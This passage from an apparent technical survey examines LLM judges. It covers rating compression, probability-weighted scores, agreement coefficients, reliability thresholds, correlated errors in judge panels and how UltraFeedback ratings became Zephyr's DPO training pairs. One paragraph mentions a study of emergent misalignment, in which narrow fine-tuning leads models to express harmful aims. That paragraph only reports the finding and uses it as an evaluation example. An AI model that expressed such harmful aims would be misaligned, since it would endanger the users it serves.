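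Redefining the labels spread the ratings out but barely changed their accuracy, measured as distance from the assigned quality. Rating five applications together reduced that distance by about 0.2 points, from an average of 0.7. The same model wrote and judged the applications, so this task may be easier than judging real applicants.

In the third setting, GPT-5-mini rated people who had typed text from 100 hard-to-read images, split over ten pages. It saw a worker's result on one random page, plus the average and standard deviation for all workers. With the ordinary labels, 56.5 percent of the ratings fell in the middle category. With labels that referred to fifths, the ratings no longer clustered in the middle, even though GPT-5-mini rated each worker separately. The ordinary scale didn't define how much better than average a worker had to be to exceed expectations, so the middle rating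 was a reasonable choice.

GPT-5-mini also estimated each worker's percentage of correct answers over all ten pages. Its estimates closely followed the formula 20.2 + 0.525 × the percentage correct on the page it saw, so a worker with 8 out of 10 on that page got an estimate of about 62. The slope of 0.525 is almost exactly the statistically optimal value, although it looks like strong compression. One page is weak evidence, and a worker who did very well on it was probably somewhat lucky. People who rated the same workers with the same information had a similar slope on average but were much less consistent, and their typical error was about 9 points larger.

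A judge with weak evidence *should* therefore give less extreme ratings. In an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, giving the judge the correct answer doubled the gap between its ratings of right and wrong answers, which fits this account. A developer should check whether the judge has the information it needs before changing the scale to remove compression.

### What might cause the crowding

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn from human text to crowd their ratings into a few categories, because performance reviews and public discussion of leaders tend to be moderate or positive. GPT-5-mini's ratings resemble those of managers, which supports this idea, but only indirectly, since nobody altered the training text to test it. Better information and clearer labels removed the crowding in the typing task, so the tendency can't be very rigid.

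Preference tuning, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer, is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it passes on people's dislike of extreme ratings. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. They compared four open-weight models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) before and after *alignment*, which here covers both preference tuning and training to follow instructions. The models used a scale from 0 to 9 to rate translations in seven language pairs and three sets of grammar corrections. Each final score was the average of ten sampled ratings.

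After alignment, the scores often piled up around 8. Sato and colleagues measured this with *kurtosis*, which is 0 for a normal distribution and rises when most values cluster in a sharp peak and a few lie far away. For English-to-German translations, Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128, while its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

Alignment raised kurtosis in all 12 combinations of model and grammar set, but in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair. It rose in all seven pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. Alignment also made most of the models better judges of translation. The correlation between their ratings and human scores rose in 24 of the 28 language-pair combinations, and all four declines were Gemma's.

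Sato and colleagues suggest that the models seemed less biased before alignment partly because they followed instructions poorly and gave somewhat random scores. The scores weren't purely random, since the unaligned Llama's had a correlation of 0.55 with human scores on Estonian-to-English translations. The experiment supports the idea that alignment is one cause of crowding, but it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction training, and these small models are now old.

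Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of crowding. A judge that gave half of its items a 2 and half an 8 would have the lowest kurtosis possible, despite using only two numbers. Sato and colleagues propose using low kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available, because kurtosis and accuracy correlated at −0.60 in their data. But some of that correlation may come from the translations. The human scores for English to German were more sharply peaked than those for any other language pair. When most translations are about equally good, a judge's scores should be close together, and any judge will have trouble ranking the translations.

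The last proposed cause is that the software reading the judge's answer usually keeps only the most likely rating and discards the probabilities of the others, which turns slight preferences into ties. This is the easiest cause to remove, but it can't explain all of the crowding, because Sato and colleagues averaged ten samples and still found crowding.

### Using the probabilities behind a rating

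Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to its possible ratings of two responses.

| Rating | Response E | Response F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% |

The most likely rating, or *mode*, is 4 for both, so the usual procedure records a tie. The *mean* multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results:

$$E: 2(0.05) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.55) + 5(0.10) = 3.7$$

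$$F: 3(0.05) + 4(0.60) + 5(0.35) = 4.3$$

F's mean rating is 0.6 points higher than E's. Calculating the means needs no extra calls because it uses information the judge had already computed. Unlike the mode, the mean treats the steps between ratings as equal. That assumption doesn't affect the order here, because F is more likely than E to get at least a 3, at least a 4 and a 5, and so would have the higher mean on any spacing that keeps the ratings in order. When two cumulative distributions cross, the spacing can determine which response has the higher mean.

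*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the mean with the mode using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained specifically to judge. It tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses with a known preference, and on 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed. A correct choice earned 1 point and a tie half a point. Across all the judges and prompt formats, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

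The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges when they rated each response individually on a scale from 1 to 9. In half of the tests, the judge wrote a brief explanation before giving its rating.

| Judge and test | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation | Mode, explanation first | Mean, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
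| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

Almost all of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from pairs where the modes tie. Without explanations, GPT-4o's modes tied in 17 percent of the RewardBench pairs, and the means picked the right response in 72 percent of those. Since a tie earns half a point, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. Llama's modes tied in 35 percent of pairs, and the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of 7.1.

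Writing an explanation before rating made the judges' probabilities more concentrated. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, and Llama's from 0.101 to 0.060. A likely reason is that a judge could write different explanations, some favourable and some critical, and once it has written a favourable one, a low rating becomes improbable. The probabilities then reflect the uncertainty that remains given that explanation, but leave out uncertainty about which explanation was right.

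With the mean, the judges scored responses more accurately in 30 of 40 comparisons when they didn't explain first. Explaining first reduced accuracy a lot for Llama on RewardBench and slightly for GPT-4o. But explanations helped small judges that had to name the better of two responses. Without them, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent. All of these judges date from 2024 and wrote only short explanations, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason at length. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 2026 factuality test, changing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

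### Repeated sampling when the probabilities are hidden

When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a developer can estimate the mean by asking for the same rating several times and averaging the answers. The sampling temperature must be above 0, or the judge will keep returning the mode.

With one sampled rating each, F beats E 53 percent of the time, and they tie 38 percent of the time. Averaging five ratings each raises F's win rate to about 89 percent, and averaging ten raises it to about 97 percent. Closer pairs need more ratings, because halving the error takes four times as many. If the judge writes a new explanation for each rating, the average also accounts for uncertainty about which explanation is right. The judgment-distribution experiments didn't test this.

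A majority vote among each response's ratings will usually give both E and F a 4, which restores the tie. Adding up votes avoids this. Suppose the judge gives only a pass or fail, with a cut score of 4, and votes ten times on each response. E passes 65 percent of the time and F 95 percent, so they average 6.5 and 9.5 passes. The totals give a finer score than any single vote, but they don't distinguish between responses that nearly always pass, even if one is much better.

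Averaging ratings or totaling votes doesn't correct a judge's severity. In Lyu and Thompson's study, the two judge configurations that combined repeated ratings had a median rating 1.5 points below the workers'. For four configurations that combined several judges, the gap was 1.3 points. They would have accepted about a third of the responses, compared with 61 percent for the workers. Averaging doesn't widen a compressed range either. If a judge gives an excellent response a 5 with 60 percent probability and a 4 otherwise, the mean is 4.6, which is further from the top of the scale than the most common rating, 5.

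*Distribution calibration*, which also uses sampled ratings, is meant to correct the crowding directly. If a judge rates 60 percent of items an 8 and people rate only 15 percent an 8, each sampled 8 gets a weight of 15/60, or one quarter, in the average. Ratings the judge underuses get larger weights. Sato and colleagues found that this usually reduced kurtosis but had mixed effects on accuracy. Llama's correlation with human scores rose from 0.35 to 0.38 on English-to-German translations and fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on English grammar corrections. Raising the temperature also spread the scores out without reliably improving them.

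This correction needs human scores to establish how often each rating should occur. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes an earlier method that needs no human scores but does require access to the model's label probabilities. The method gives the model an empty input such as "N/A", measures which labels the model makes more probable, and adjusts the probabilities to compensate.

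Widening the scale may not relieve the crowding, because a judge may not use the extra numbers. When the judgment-distribution experiments replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of ties between GPT-4o's modes on RewardBench rose from 17 to 20 percent, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's modes tied less often, but their accuracy didn't improve. The extra numbers did help when the rating was the mean rounded to a whole number. GPT-4o's ties fell from 16 to 3 percent and Llama's from 26 to 7 percent, and accuracy rose by 1.3 and 3.5 points. The unrounded mean gained nothing from the wider scale, since it could already fall between two whole numbers. On a wide scale, the mean can also be harder to compute, because some models split a number such as 85 into two tokens.

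Sato and colleagues had more success changing the rating range than using calibration or temperature, but the best range depended on the model and the task. For English-to-German translations, Gemma did better with 1 to 100 than with 0 to 9, though its correlation with human scores reached only 0.14. For grammar corrections, Llama did best with 1 to 5. Li and colleagues cite research in which people rating machine-written text agreed more closely on fine-grained scales, but in their own comparison, AI judges agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5. A developer who can't see the model's probabilities would do better to average repeated ratings on a short scale than to ask once for a number out of 100. They can check the range on a small set of human scores.

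## Agreement between judge models and what it shows

Nobody can observe the latent quality of a response, so developers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings with those from another run of the same judge, from other judges or from people. A judge can do well in one comparison and badly in another. The result also depends on the agreement coefficient, because coefficients differ in which disagreements they count.

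### Six coefficients for judges X and Y

X gave responses A to D ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 1, while Y gave them 3, 2, 2 and 1. They gave the same rating only to D, so their *percent agreement* is 25 percent. This measure treats a 5 and a 4 as no closer than a 5 and a 1, and it includes agreement by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who choose between two labels and both use the same one for 95 percent of items. If they assigned labels at random with those frequencies, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the items, so an agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

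*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. Write $p_o$ for the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each one uses each label. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *Weighted kappa* also accounts for how far apart the two ratings are, usually by squaring the difference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the average expected by chance. X and Y are 2 points apart on three responses and agree on the fourth, so their average squared difference is 3. The average expected by chance, found by pairing each of X's ratings with each of Y's, is 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40.

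*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, but it works with any number of judges, can handle missing ratings and lets the analyst choose how to measure the distance between ratings. It also estimates chance agreement from the pooled ratings of all the judges. For X and Y, alpha is 0.16 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.42 if only their order counts and 0.32 if distance is the squared difference between ratings. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which distance measure was used.

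The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variance of the ratings into a part from the responses, a part from the judges' severity and a remainder. For X and Y, an analysis of variance gives mean squares of 3.17 for responses, 4.5 for judges and 0.5 for the remainder. The variance from responses is then (3.17 − 0.5)/2 = 1.33, the variance from severity is (4.5 − 0.5)/4 = 1, and the remainder is 0.5. There are two versions of the coefficient:

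$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1.33}{1.33 + 0.5} = 0.73 \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{1.33}{1.33 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.47$$

The consistency version leaves out severity, which in Sunkavalli's essay audit was 16.7 percent of the variance.

| Coefficient | X and Y | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 25% | Luck, and how far apart the ratings are |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.32 | Whether disagreement comes from severity or from different opinions |
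| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | The same |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.47 | The same |
| ICC, consistency | 0.73 | A constant difference in severity |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | Differences in severity and in spread |

The gap between 0.47 and 0.73 comes from Y's severity, which a mean offset could correct. The gap between 0.73 and 0.94 comes from Y's narrower range, which linear equating could correct. None of the six coefficients measures whether either judge is right, and the 0.94 describes only how well the judges would agree after both corrections, so a developer who reports it alone should say whether those corrections were applied.

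### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight judge models perform the same evaluations three times. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, alpha across the runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61 percent of cases.

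Much of this inconsistency probably came from random sampling. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated evaluations with 16 judges at temperature 0 and found an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench. The models also differed between the two studies, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked Qwen3 whether summaries were faithful to their articles, its accuracy was 79.4 percent in an average sampled run, 79.2 percent with sampling turned off, and 80.6 percent when three sampled runs voted. They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but accuracy drops only 0.2 points compared with one sampled run. A developer who turns it off mainly loses the benefit of voting.

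A judge model that gives consistent ratings may be repeating the same mistake. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so the answer in the first position should have won half the time. Qwen3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but its share of wins for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from half. Its kappa on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, was 0.29, the third lowest of 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, but its share of wins for the first answer was 12.5 points away from half.

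On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human verdict in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, explains only part of it. With three equally common outcomes, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 expected with two equally common outcomes.

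The choice of benchmark changed which judges looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. Human raters don't share a single standard either. In the summary ratings that Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed, experts agreed with each other fairly well on factual consistency (an alpha of 0.80) but not on relevance (0.40). Between experts and crowd workers, alpha never exceeded 0.25, so no judge could agree closely with both groups.

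Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, made all but the last of these checks in a study of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the models' sentence completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. To check these ratings, Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4.1-mini rate 100 of the same completions.

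| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Haiku with itself, three runs (ICC) | 0.977 |
| Haiku with GPT-4.1-mini (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.627 |
| Haiku with GPT-4.1-mini (Pearson correlation) | 0.656 |
| Average gap between the two judges | 2.27 points |

Part of the disagreement came from how the judges used the scale. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81 percent of the completions a 0 or a 10, compared with 39 percent for Haiku. The alpha was just below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. Haiku's high agreement with itself, which Schreiber and Goldstein offer as reassurance, provides little, because a judge can be consistently wrong and nobody compared either judge with people. Their conclusions rest on differences between models rated by the same judge, which wouldn't change if that judge were equally harsh or lenient with every model. But the judges' different use of the endpoints could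 change the size of those differences.

### Six judges and twelve people

In their study of rating ranges, Li, Zhao and colleagues used ICCs to measure absolute agreement among judge models, among people and between the two groups. The judge models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. They and 12 graduate students rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks.

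| Range | Reliability of the 12 people's average | Reliability of the 6 judges' average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The judges agreed with each other most on the 0 to 10 scale, where they agreed least with people. Overall, they agreed with people slightly more on 0 to 5 than on 0 to 100, but this didn't hold on every benchmark. Agreement with people was highest on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench and on 0 to 100 for sentence similarity.

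Pooling the benchmarks also hid large differences between tasks. These are the results for 0 to 5:

| Task | People's average | Judges' average | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 |
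| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 |

Even the low figures flatter a single judge, because they describe an average of six. If the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of $R$, one judge drawn from the group has a reliability of

$$\frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}.$$

For the summaries, this gives 0.18 for one judge and 0.53 for one person. The larger number of people doesn't explain the difference between the panels, since averaging six people's ratings would still give about 0.87. All of these estimates are rough because each task has only 25 items, but the gap is wide. Developers use AI judges most for open-ended answers and summaries, because simpler methods can often grade the other tasks.

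The ICC can be lower on a task where the judges' ratings are closer to people's, because it compares disagreement with the differences between items. The average gap between the judges' and the people's ratings was 8.5 percent of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2 percent on sentence similarity, yet the ICC was 0.52 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on sentence similarity. Pairs of sentences range from unrelated to identical, while the MT-Bench answers probably differed much less in quality, so a small disagreement lowered the ICC more.

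### The 0.7 criterion and the spread of the responses

This property complicates attempts to set a minimum reliability for judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* proposes a test in two phases. A judge first rates the same responses with the original prompt and the three slightly altered versions, and an analyst fits the graded response model. One measure, prompt consistency, tracks how far the variation in quality among responses with the same rating changes from one version of the prompt to another. It should vary by less than 10 percent. The other is *marginal reliability*,

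$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \text{average } \sigma^2},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a response's estimated quality and $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A value of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variance reflects differences between responses and 30 percent is measurement error. Judges that exceed 0.7 and have consistent prompts go on to the second phase, which compares their quality estimates with estimates from human ratings.

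None of the seven judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models) passed the first phase on every criterion. On the helpfulness of chatbot answers, GPT-4o passed with a reliability of 0.84, while GPT-4o-mini failed with 0.67. On the naturalness of dialogue, replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point scale raised GPT-4o's reliability from 0.57 to 0.95. A 7-point scale did not consistently raise reliability further.

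High reliability didn't guarantee validity. When the judges rated generated images, their reliabilities were between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings had a near-zero correlation with people's. In the second phase, most judges reserved the top and bottom ratings for more extreme responses than people did, which fits the compression described earlier.

Under the framework, a coefficient below 0.7 means that the model itself is unfit to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that the coefficient also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose a judge's quality estimates always have an error variance of 0.25, and a developer tests the judge on four sets of responses.

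| Variance in quality among the responses | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |

The same judge passes on the most varied set and fails on the others. The graded response model makes this hard to notice because it sets the standard deviation of quality to 1 for every set, so when the responses in a set are close in quality, the judge appears to have poor discrimination.

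The paper demonstrates the problem with 210 constructed answers to science questions, each paired with a checklist of ten claims. The author knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.7 percent of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the answers, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would also have seemed unreliable.

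The near match is partly a coincidence, because Haiku's errors clustered within answers and pushed the coefficient back up. A simulation gives cleaner evidence, with KR-20 rising from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied while the error rate stayed at 4.7 percent. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a judge that was wrong 10 percent of the time (0.451) and a judge that was wrong 20 percent of the time but rated a more varied set of answers (0.457).

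The 0.7 criterion uses a different coefficient from KR-20, but both compare error with the spread of the responses, so the objection also applies here. The framework's own results support it. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a dialogue reply was understandable, a yes-or-no question. It seems more likely that nearly all the replies were understandable, or that two categories were too few, than that all seven models were unable to judge this. A wide spread can also make a judge look more reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein selected similar numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring completions for their check, which probably made the alpha higher than it would be for a typical batch.

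Low reliability is still a sign that the ratings can't separate these particular responses. To learn about the judge itself, a developer needs correct labels, or at least several versions of the prompt. In the checklist experiment, comparison with the correct labels showed that Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of missing claims and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. Its errors were nearly all lenient, which no reliability coefficient would have shown.

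Consistency between criteria can even be a symptom of poor judging. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B rate answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most of the rank correlations between these criteria were above 0.93. Some overlap is natural, since a better model may be better at everything, but conciseness and completeness should sometimes conflict. The ratings also explained the judges' overall verdicts poorly, leaving 26 percent of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. Agreement between judges can be misleading in the same way. In the hate speech ratings, judges agreed closely on questions with disordered thresholds.

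### Why a larger panel helps so little

Many developers average the ratings of several judges or let them vote. Suppose each of $k$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the sum contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\rho\sigma^2.$$

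The first term is the independent part of the error and shrinks as the panel grows, while the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the error of a nine-judge average has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is 0.68, and an infinite panel would only reduce it to 0.63. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every judge shares. If all nine rate long answers half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high.

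The same formula gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine models was equivalent to. The models came from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

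The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for Qwen3 32B alone. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two related tasks, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than the average verdict, but 9 percent of them were still wrong.

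Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because people disagreed strongly on a third of the items. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so a shared difficulty with disputed items explains only a small part of the 0.39. The test used just three broad levels of disagreement, though, and a finer measure of difficulty might explain somewhat more.

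Other measurements from 2026 are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests AI-generated labels for products in online shops, used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt and estimated that they were worth 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, did the same type of analysis as Kohli with 32 judges and found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

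Li, Yu and Li also asked how well the panel reproduced the split in human opinion. If 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent another and 10 percent a third, an ideal panel would split the same way. The 32 judges came about as close to the human split as two to four randomly chosen people would. More judges of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the panel had already reached at least 94 percent of the estimated limit.

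More accurate judge models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks and found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate pairs were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Models with shared characteristics also agreed more on wrong answers, but even models with no known connection could match closely. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

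Panels can still be worthwhile. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, and in the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the average of the six judges agreed with people better (0.853) than the best single judge, GPT-4o (0.816). A developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one. The estimates of two or three effective votes come from verdicts that are either right or wrong, so the figure for graded ratings could differ.

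With labelled data, a developer can choose judges whose errors overlap less. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A measure of the panel's error diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This small gain might disappear on new items, but replacing up to two of the strongest judges with weaker ones did not lower the majority vote's accuracy.

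## How ratings are cut into binary labels in practice

Developers can binarize ratings from one judge or a panel by applying a cut score, or by pairing responses to the same prompt and labeling the higher-rated one "chosen" and the other "rejected." The two methods discard different information.

| In the ratings | After a cut score | After pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | Only the side of the cut remains | Gone, so the chosen response may be poor |
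| Margin | Gone, so 3 and 5 may both be a pass | Gone, so 5 against 1 looks like 5 against 4 |
| Ties | Many unequal responses become tied | Tied responses get no label or an arbitrary one |
| Profile across criteria | Gone if the analyst averages the criteria first | Gone if the analyst averages the criteria first |
| Judge's uncertainty | Gone, so a doubtful pass looks like a clear one | Gone, so a doubtful win looks like a clear one |

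Analysts often average a response's ratings across criteria before binarizing them, so the loss of its rating profile is easy to overlook. A response rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness has the same average as one rated 3 for both. Analysts can keep this difference by binarizing each criterion separately.

### From GPT-4's ratings to Zephyr's training pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received a description of each level and all four responses at once, and gave a reason for each rating. In separate calls, GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score.

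Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used these ratings to train a small chatbot called Zephyr with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO adjusts a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without training a separate reward model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the others. They drew at random instead of always rejecting the lowest-scoring response because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task.

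Suppose GPT-4 rates four responses as follows.

| Response | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| M | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| N | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |

K and L tie for the highest mean. If the software happens to choose K, the rejected response is L, M or N with equal probability, and the margin is 0, 0.25 or 2.75 points, respectively. DPO receives the same kind of label in all three cases. The procedure also keeps only one of the six possible comparisons, so it discards the order of L, M and N.

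The *Zephyr* paper gives two descriptions of how the rejected response is randomly drawn, and they differ on ties. In one, it can be any of the three remaining responses, which allows the label "K beat L" even though their scores are equal. In the other, it must have a lower score than the chosen response, which rules out L.

*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses a different rule for the same ratings. It breaks ties in favour of the longer response, then draws the rejected response from those that rank lower. This avoids picking a winner arbitrarily, but it trains the model to prefer the longer response when GPT-4 rated two equally. The paper also makes pairs for individual criteria, which keeps part of the profile and increases the number of training examples from 57,266 with the overall ranking alone to 202,887.

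Close average ratings are common in UltraFeedback. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, calculated the differences between these averages, leaving out ties. The differences ranged from 0.25 to 4 points, and larger ones were rarer.

### A correction that changed half of the winners

Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, sorted Zephyr's training pairs by score and found bad responses at the top. These responses had an overall score of 10, the highest possible, even though GPT-4's critiques of them were very negative. Argilla found hundreds of such cases.

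The problem also revealed which score Zephyr had used. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the highest mean score, but according to Argilla, the pairs came from the overall score that accompanied the critique. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the binarized dataset in the same way as Argilla. In the example above, M wins on the overall score, while K or L wins on the mean.

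Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four ratings, and the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. The faulty 10s can't explain most of these changes, because Argilla had narrowed that problem to about 2,000 examples, which could affect at most 3 percent of the prompts. The rest must come from GPT-4's two sets of scores ranking the responses differently, or from ties for first place that the two versions broke differently.

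Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, with Zephyr's recipe otherwise unchanged. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older model, Notus won 91.4 percent of comparisons and Zephyr 90.6 percent. Argilla presents this as an improvement, but the 0.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 1 percentage point because AlpacaEval has only 805 questions.

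Replacing half of the chosen responses made no clear difference. Perhaps most of the replacements were about as good as the originals, in which case the original labels were close to random. The benchmarks may also not be sensitive enough to detect a difference, since GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and both models did well on them.

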